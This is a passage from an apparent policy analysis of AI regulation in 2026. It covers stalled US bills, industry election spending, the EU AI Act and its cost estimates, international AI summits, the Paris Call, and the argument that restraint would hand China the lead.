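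On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill that would create an AI safety board with 45 days' access to models. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome doesn't show how the Senate would have voted.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Nor had the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October.

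| Proposal | Main feature | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | State-style disclosure and licensed auditors | Discussion draft of June; the sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Tiered duties and emergency suspension of models | Introduced and sent to two House committees on 23 July |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks | Duty of care and a power to block models | Stalled since late September without a published text |
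| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Warner's bill | AI safety board with 45-day access | Blocked on 29 September |
| Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer plan | Broad bipartisan safety legislation | Outline released on 19 November |

The last of these comes from two House Democrats and a Republican (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). AI bills have attracted bipartisan sponsors more easily than they have reached the floor. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

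### Election money

Companies that wanted preemption also tried to elect people who would vote for it. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, the best-known contribution was Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action. These are early fundraising totals and pledges, not final spending, but they suggest that the industry groups began with several times as much money.

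Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, its main target when he ran for Congress, and planned to spend many millions of dollars against him. Targeting him was probably also a warning to other state legislators.

The industry's election spending seems to have achieved little. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the elections and that groups favouring safety rules did well. It also found little sign that the issue of AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so candidates backed by safety groups may have benefited from a good year for the party. The results are therefore better evidence that the industry could not use money to punish supporters of regulation than that voters demanded regulation.

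Any bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then be able to insist on narrower preemption or a federal floor. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any AI law will need the signature of a president who ordered his Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

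## Whether the EU AI Act holds back innovation

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for frontier models across the EU market, something the US Congress has not managed to do. American opponents of regulation often cite the Act as a warning, and many European companies want it cut back. But some of the most expensive rules they complain about have not taken effect yet, and those rules apply to uses of AI such as hiring software, not to frontier models.

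### What the Act requires

The Act regulates AI models and uses of AI separately. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Providers of these models must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and document the models for regulators and for businesses that build on them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

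Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). But developers do not need official approval to release a model.

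The Act makes two concessions that matter to startups. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. This largely settles the investor Guido Appenzeller's question about whose computation counts, at least in Europe.

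The rules for high-risk uses apply whatever the size of the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system (a set of written procedures for building and checking the product). A seven-person company selling recruitment software could face more paperwork, relative to its size, than OpenAI.

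### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties on general-purpose models only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice with the details. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models are expected to write a safety framework, assess each model against it, use outside evaluators in many cases, and send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

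Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties behind it are binding either way. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies, though it doesn't guarantee compliance, and companies that don't sign must show it some other way. Only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company has complied, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

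The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His objection has some merit, because officials can come to judge everyone by a voluntary document whose details no parliament voted on. Meta also had a commercial reason to refuse. The largest version of its Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too many for the open-source exemption, and Meta cannot control a model once it has released the weights. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it does not have to use the Code's methods to do so.

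xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions over-reach. This is a surprising choice if safety rules are what holds developers back. It may also show how little a signature costs, since xAI got an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index a year later.

Other critics thought the developers had too much influence over the Code. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, under chairs who included Yoshua Bengio. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model providers had privileged access. The providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit and vote on questions through an app. The chairs did need to know what developers could realistically do,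 but that did not justify giving rights groups so much less time. The third draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights, a change that rights groups had feared. Meta's refusal to sign the Code shows that industry did not get everything it wanted, but it does not rule out that developers had too much influence.

Academics complained about both too much detail and too little. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) noted that a draft ran to about 50 pages and called the Act's requirements a substantial burden for ordinary machine learning researchers. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) found that the Code did not adequately explain how to turn its requirements into effective risk management. Both complaints can be true, since a long document can still leave developers unsure what officials will accept.

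Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what companies had already published about their practices. For most of the measures, they found similar statements from at least five companies. A published statement doesn't prove that a company does what it describes, but the comparison suggests that most of the Code's safety measures are ones that leading developers had already said they would take.

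### The campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused the next day. Mistral signed the Code of Practice soon afterwards.

The executives' best argument was that companies could not prepare for rules when nobody had written the technical standards. The European standards bodies had missed a deadline in April 2025 and then missed another in August. The first standard came out only in October 2026, according to the Parliament's briefing. The lack of standards was a much better reason to delay the high-risk rules than the rules on general-purpose models, for which the Code was about to appear.

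Within months, the Commission changed its mind. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay to the high-risk rules, as Euronews (2025) reported. Days earlier, 127 civil society groups and trade unions had published a letter calling the plans a historic rollback of digital rights. They argued that delay also harms people. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in early 2027 will not have the protections the Act originally promised, even if compliance becomes easier later.

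The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that delays in standards and national preparations had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk uses. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

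| Rules | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026; models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Notices for chatbots and labels for AI content | August 2026 | In force; systems already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
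| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material | Added by the omnibus | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |

The chief executives therefore got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses, but none for frontier models. Campaigners also won some changes to the Commission's proposal. The Commission had proposed ending public registration for systems that providers judge to be exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final law keeps a shorter form of registration. The Commission had also wanted to move the duty to support staff's understanding of AI from companies to governments, but the law keeps a weaker version of that duty on companies.

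In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus's changes as "more cosmetic than real" because the heavy demands on high-risk systems remain. She is right about most of the requirements, but the omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, which only the smallest could use before, and moves AI in machinery to that sector's own rules.

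One part of the new timetable could discourage innovation directly. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, in which case all of them apply. A company with an old hiring tool will therefore have a reason to leave it unchanged, even if a redesign would make it more accurate or less biased.

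Enforcement against model developers has so far consisted mainly of questions. The AI Office can order a model off the market, but according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to start with a technical discussion with the company. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's break-ins, including how they had changed their safety practices.

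Several groups want stricter enforcement of the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes a letter asking EU leaders to enforce it fully. The signatories include The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They point out that the strictest duties rely on developers' reports about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those reports. They also argue that enforcement would help European companies. That is plausible for companies that build on American models and need reliable information about them, but less so for Mistral, which has to meet the same duties as Google with far less money.

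### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost predates the final law. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that the Commission's proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%.

The Center drew on a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and others. For a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, the study put the total cost of five requirements at €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. That total included €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €7,764 for human oversight.

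Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who co-wrote the study, replied that the Center had misused their work. The 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI. It was also a worst case, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. If a company already tests its software for accuracy, the cost of those tests does not come from the Act.

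The table shows how much these two assumptions matter. It starts from €182 billion of AI spending, because 17% of that is €31 billion.

| Share of spending on high-risk AI | Extra cost of those systems | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | €31 billion |
| 58% | 17% | €18 billion |
| 15% | 17% | €4.6 billion |
| 10% | 17% | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | 8.5%, if companies already do half the work | €1.5 billion |
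| 5% | 8.5% | €0.8 billion |

The critics were right that €31 billion was far too high for the law as proposed, but the Commission's range may have been too low. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI examined 106 business uses of AI and found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could be as high as 58%. A company that can't tell whether its use is high-risk has to pay a lawyer either way, and the CEPS study did not estimate the cost of that uncertainty.

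Another much-quoted figure, €400,000 for a small business, comes from the same study. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost up to €330,000, and a year's upkeep would add €71,400. A company with no such system could face this total, but it is not a typical cost per product. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still gives both figures as upper estimates, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses them to explain why companies might look for ways around the Act.

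None of this measures what the Act costs a frontier developer. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and national governments added one later.

### A frontier developer and a small firm

An example with partly invented figures shows how differently the Act can affect companies. Suppose a frontier developer has €20 billion in revenue and spends €500 million on training a model. To follow the Code, it spends another €30 million: €18 million on 60 employees at €300,000 each, €10 million on outside evaluators and computing for tests, and €2 million on lawyers.

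A second developer trains a model just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The training would take about 7 million hours of H100 time with the chips running at 40% of their top speed, which costs about €14 million at €2 an hour. This developer has €100 million in revenue and needs only a €5 million compliance programme.

The third company sells software that ranks job applicants. It has €2 million in revenue, and its product cost €170,000 to build. For this company, the table uses the CEPS study's costs, including the lowest figure for a new quality management system (€193,000) and a year's upkeep.

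| Company | First-year compliance cost | Share of training or development cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | €30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| Developer just above 10^25 | €5 million | 36% | 5% |
| Recruitment software firm, no quality system | €294,000 | 173% | 15% |
| The same firm, with a suitable quality system already | €29,000 | 17% | 1.5% |

The frontier developer would do much of this work without the Code. If it would do two-thirds of the work anyway, the Code adds €10 million, or 2% of the training cost. The recruitment firm's burden depends mostly on whether it already has a quality system, so the omnibus's simpler version of that system could matter more than the delay it grants. If the simpler version halves the cost of setting up and running the system, the firm's bill falls to about 8% of revenue, which is still a lot for a company that may not be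 profitable. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, which is close to the figure in the last row.

The frontier developer probably worries more about delays and fines than about paperwork. If a new model would add 10% to its revenue, each week of delay would cost it €38 million, more than it would spend on compliance in a year. The Code does not require the developer to wait for officials to approve its report, but a fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million. The developer might therefore delay a European launch because a rule is unclear, even if following the rule would be cheap.

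### Investment and delayed launches

Europe is far behind the United States in AI. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024 and three from European ones. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and most of its high-risk rules still don't apply. The Act could have affected the 2024 figures only by making investors nervous in advance.

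Britain is a useful comparison because it has no equivalent of the Act. The same index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, about 4% as much, although Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's. Being outside the EU's rules has not been enough to close the gap. The Act's first duties also didn't scare investors away from Mistral, the most prominent European company they apply to. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began, mostly from ASML, another signatory of the letter asking for a pause. However, one company's success doesn't show whether the Act discouraged people from founding other startups.

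Some AI products have launched late in the EU, but companies mostly blamed laws other than the AI Act. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after Britain and the United States, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after the same authority objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Apple held back its AI features that year because of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. European customers may not care which law delayed a product, but repealing the AI Act would not have brought any of these products sooner.

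Since August 2026, companies have begun adapting products to the Act. *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to put an invisible watermark in text from future Claude models, and that OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data. These measures add work but don't keep models out of Europe. A lawyer who advises companies on the Act called it "a messy piece of legislation" in comments to Axios.

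Companies also report confusion in surveys. In a 2025 survey that Amazon commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners, about two-thirds of European businesses said they did not understand their responsibilities under the Act. Amazon has an interest in that result, but Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has found something similar. Many companies that had considered AI but not adopted it cited unclear legal consequences, though more cited a lack of expertise. Eurostat also found that the share of companies with at least ten employees using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The Act did not stop adoption, but nobody knows how fast adoption would have grown without it.

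### What happened after the GDPR

Economists have had much longer to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, than the AI Act. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that soon after the GDPR took effect, the number of venture capital deals for EU technology companies fell by about 26% relative to deals for American companies. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that it cut the profits of companies exposed to it by about 8%, with little effect on the largest technology firms.

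Research on the GDPR is the best evidence that a European digital law can reduce innovation, and it is hard to dismiss because three teams found harm using different data. It also supports the fear that small companies suffer most. But the GDPR applies to almost any business that holds personal data, whereas the AI Act's expensive rules apply to a list of uses and a few very large models. Some of the decline these studies found was intended. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones two years after the law, and a privacy law is supposed to make companies keep less data about people.

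French labour law, which gets stricter when a company reaches 50 employees, may be a closer parallel for the high-risk rules. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size innovated less, apparently because growing would bring new duties. They estimated that this reduced French innovation by about 5%, though the loss was in small improvements rather than major inventions. The omnibus extends some of the Act's relief for small companies to slightly larger ones, which raises the size at which growth brings new duties but does not remove the threshold.

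### Capital, energy and 27 markets

Europe's other disadvantages are older than the Act and probably bigger. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which critics of EU regulation often quote, found that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States, and that its companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Both are serious handicaps in frontier AI because training takes so much money and power. The €30 million compliance bill in the example is small by comparison.

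The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), blames Europe's weak technology sector mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, difficulty attracting foreign talent, and a single market that is still divided. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that trade barriers within Europe were equivalent to tariffs of 44% on goods and 110% on services. An AI startup in Lisbon that wants customers in Germany, Poland and Italy has to deal with several languages and sets of tax and employment rules, regardless of the AI Act. However, Draghi also criticised the burden of EU technology rules, and Europe's other problems do not justify adding to them.

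The Act could help innovation by reducing fragmentation, because it replaces what might have been 27 national AI laws with one. American companies have asked Congress for something similar. But national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and several governments were late in setting theirs up. Some fragmentation will return if these authorities interpret the rules differently. For example, if Paris and Warsaw disagree about the same hiring rule, a firm that sells recruitment software in both countries will need advice in each.

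## What international summits should achieve

The EU can fine a developer that sells in Europe, but it has little say over what a laboratory in California or Beijing trains for its own use. Since 2023 governments have held summits partly to agree on such questions, but attendees want different things. Safety researchers want governments to agree on limits for the most dangerous models. Companies and many host governments want investment and wider adoption, while poorer countries want computing power, training and a say in the rules.

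### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government planned the Bletchley summit of November 2023 around severe risks from frontier models and invited only about 100 people. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading developers met heads of government and agreed to let governments test new models before release, but they took on no legal duties. Britain also commissioned the review that became the International AI Safety Report. Safety researchers had rarely had this much attention from politicians, including American and Chinese ones.

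The Seoul summit of May 2024 was shorter and partly online. Developers promised to publish safety frameworks, but have done so unevenly. In a less well-known commitment, twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe, and planned to discuss proposals before the next summit. China took part but did not sign. The hosts also made innovation and inclusion official goals alongside safety.

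The thresholds never appeared, because the next host had a different agenda. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India chose the name AI Impact Summit a year later.

In the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, Trump returned to office and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's. France now had its own developer, Mistral, to promote, and the disaster that people discussed at Bletchley had not happened. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on access to AI, jobs, energy use and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries.

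The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also warned against working with authoritarian governments. The administration did not publish a detailed objection, but his speech suggests that it was unlikely to support a statement on inclusive global governance that China had signed. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, which the prime minister's spokesman denied. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with both a concern for national security and a wish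 to please Washington.

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Bengio was similarly disappointed. They thought AI was improving quickly and that governments had spent one of their few joint meetings on other subjects. Investors and European startups had more to like. So did people who work on open and public-interest technology, because the summit launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million. The summit also gave far more attention to work and the environment than Bletchley had.

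The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. India's government reported more than $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure. Developers promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, which matters in a country where hundreds of millions of people don't speak English. The United States signed the declaration, which contained no binding commitments. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that Washington would "totally reject global governance of AI". Sam Altman suggested at the same event that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

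Summits moved to adoption and investment partly because of industry lobbying, but also because most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and their governments reasonably ask what a summit can do for them. The governments that had promised thresholds in Seoul could still have discussed them at a summit on investment, but they let the subject drop.

### Who had a seat

Before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, complained in a letter to the British prime minister that it had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, praised the testing commitments but warned that governments risked entrenching "a handful of private actors".

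Poorer countries had a similar complaint. Only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) signed the Bletchley declaration. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Only the G7 members took part in all seven.

Later summits were much bigger. France invited more than 1,000 people from about 100 countries, and New Delhi drew hundreds of thousands of visitors. But these figures are a poor measure of influence, because most visitors to an exhibition have no part in negotiating the declaration.

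Wider participation also changes a meeting's agenda. Before the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Campaigners who want both more seats for poorer countries and more time on catastrophic risk may have to choose, at least until those countries have the computing power and expertise they want.

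A small meeting can agree on more, but it has less claim to speak for everybody. The few countries that could break limits on frontier training matter most for those limits, and a treaty among the other 180 or so would restrain nobody close to the frontier. Leaving out 118 countries is much harder to defend when the rules cover who gets access to AI or who pays when it does harm across borders.

### Évian and Geneva

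France hosted the G7 summit at Évian on 15–17 June 2026 and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. The leaders' clearest commitments on AI were about protecting children, such as by making chatbots suit a user's age and acting together against AI-generated images of child abuse. They also discussed incident sharing, supply chains and infrastructure. Their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, a G7 scheme in which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks, although ministers had updated it in May.

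Three weeks later the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 member states could take part alongside companies, academics and campaigners. The UN's scientific panel presented its first report. The panel's co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

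Tanner and colleagues describe a private discussion among specialists after the Dialogue's Geneva session. Several considered the session a qualified success, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The Dialogue also has a weak mandate, since the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

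Washington was still open to some international agreements. In late June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and minerals. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined the partnership at that meeting. Three months later leaders from all four backed a call for tighter control of frontier models, so they evidently thought they could do both.

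China was building its own institution. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to share innovation.

### The September call

The break-ins of summer 2026 brought severe risks back to the top of the agenda. After Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly warned about the pace of development, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB why he was contacting other countries. He said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The comparison is a fair reason to investigate, but governments already license arms makers and have inspectors who know what to look for,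 while most have neither for AI.

Støre began messaging other leaders. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that his country would join (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). On 21 September, as leaders gathered at the UN in New York, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their text.

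The signatories asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

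The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, described the leaders' appeal as a call for binding safety measures. The leaders do want binding measures, but their call is not itself binding. They also direct their demand for mandatory tests at companies, which cannot impose tests on their competitors. Only the signatories' parliaments can do that, and the call sets no deadline for them to act.

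Reports differ about France's involvement. The Journal described an "emerging alliance" that included Macron, who had discussed AI rules with Carney that month, while Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed. The launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and none is French. Both reports can be right, because France was pursuing the same subject through the UN Security Council, which met on AI two days later. As Le Monde Informatique cautions, not signing is different from opposing the idea. Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China were also missing from the list.

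In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' statements and said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

### The Paris Call

Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The resulting Paris Call differs from the September text in that companies signed it alongside governments. The list published that day in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The other four signatories are organisations that work on AI safety or foreign policy, including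 Bengio's LawZero and the French non-profit SaferAI. No union, consumer group or civil rights organisation was on the list.

A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had been added, and Sakana AI was missing. The declaration was open to new signatures, which probably explains the extra countries. Sakana AI's absence may just be a mistake.

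The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also agreed that developers will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, disclose known risks, and be able to shut down models they control, even during training or internal use. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and everyone will work towards faster warnings about serious incidents.

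The promise about training and internal use is the most valuable, since it covers the stage when the Hugging Face break-in happened. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if somebody notices the problem and decides to use it, and it can't stop downloaded copies of open-weight models.

| Question | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | Mandatory before release, with enough access for evaluators | Developers support it "where appropriate", in line with existing practice |
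| Incident reports | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Signatories align definitions and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | None; signatories build on existing networks |
| Shutdown of models | Not covered | Developers promise a mechanism for models they control |
| Shared limit on risk | Mentions capability thresholds without setting any | None |
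| Deadline | None | None |

The Paris Call is weaker than the September text on outside testing, probably because the companies that would be tested had to agree to it. Its reference to "existing practices" can require little of a developer that has none. In exchange, Macron got promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a text signed only by governments could not contain.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) thought the Paris Call was too weak. In September 2025, CeSIA helped organise an appeal, signed by more than 200 prominent people, for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system may cross. The Paris Call contains no red lines, and that deadline is a few weeks away. Its defenders could answer that common tests must come first, because governments cannot enforce a limit that each of them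 measures differently. That argument would be more convincing if the signatories had set a date for the tests.

The missing signatures matter at least as much as the statement's wording. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September call, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, were missing from both published lists. Britain's signature is more encouraging for the organisers. Britain had refused the 2025 statement for saying too little about security, and this one deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

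### A framework within a year

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

A year is very short for a treaty. Negotiators took about three years to write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force two years later. A year might be enough for a much looser framework, with an agreed list of serious incidents and somewhere to report them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. The Dialogue's last authorised session, in May 2027, would be an obvious place to present a draft.

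### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

American officials mostly reject such a framework because they are competing with China. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, China will eventually have the most capable models and the military and economic advantages that come with them. The same dangerous technology would then be controlled by a government that doesn't answer to voters or allow a free press to report accidents. People can hold this view without thinking AI is safe, because they may consider it so powerful that who controls it matters more than anything else.

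Trump has stated versions of this position throughout the autumn. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he refused in October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

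There is good evidence that the competition between the United States and China is close. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier. China also has a poor record on arms control talks. It refused to join American and Russian negotiations on nuclear weapons in 2020, and in 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

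But how much of their lead American developers would lose by holding back depends on how much they hold back. In this invented example, they are six months ahead of China, and both countries normally progress at the same speed. The last column shows what happens if half of China's progress comes from copying American work, so that it slows when American work slows.

| American pace | Time until China catches up | The same, if half of China's progress is copied |
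|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of full speed | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete stop | 6 months | 12 months |

The competition argument is right that a permanent unilateral slowdown would lose the lead in every case, but a year at three-quarters speed would use up at most three months of it. Most measures governments have discussed at summits are milder still. Reporting incidents takes staff time, and tests before release may delay a sale by some weeks while research continues. Officials who say that any robust regulation would hand China the lead are treating these measures as a complete stop.

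The size of the American lead is also disputed. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. This five-to-one advantage suggests that the United States could be somewhat cautious and still stay ahead. It is weaker evidence of a lead in the models themselves, since Chinese developers have stayed close to their rivals with far less computing power.

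### Whether rivals would agree

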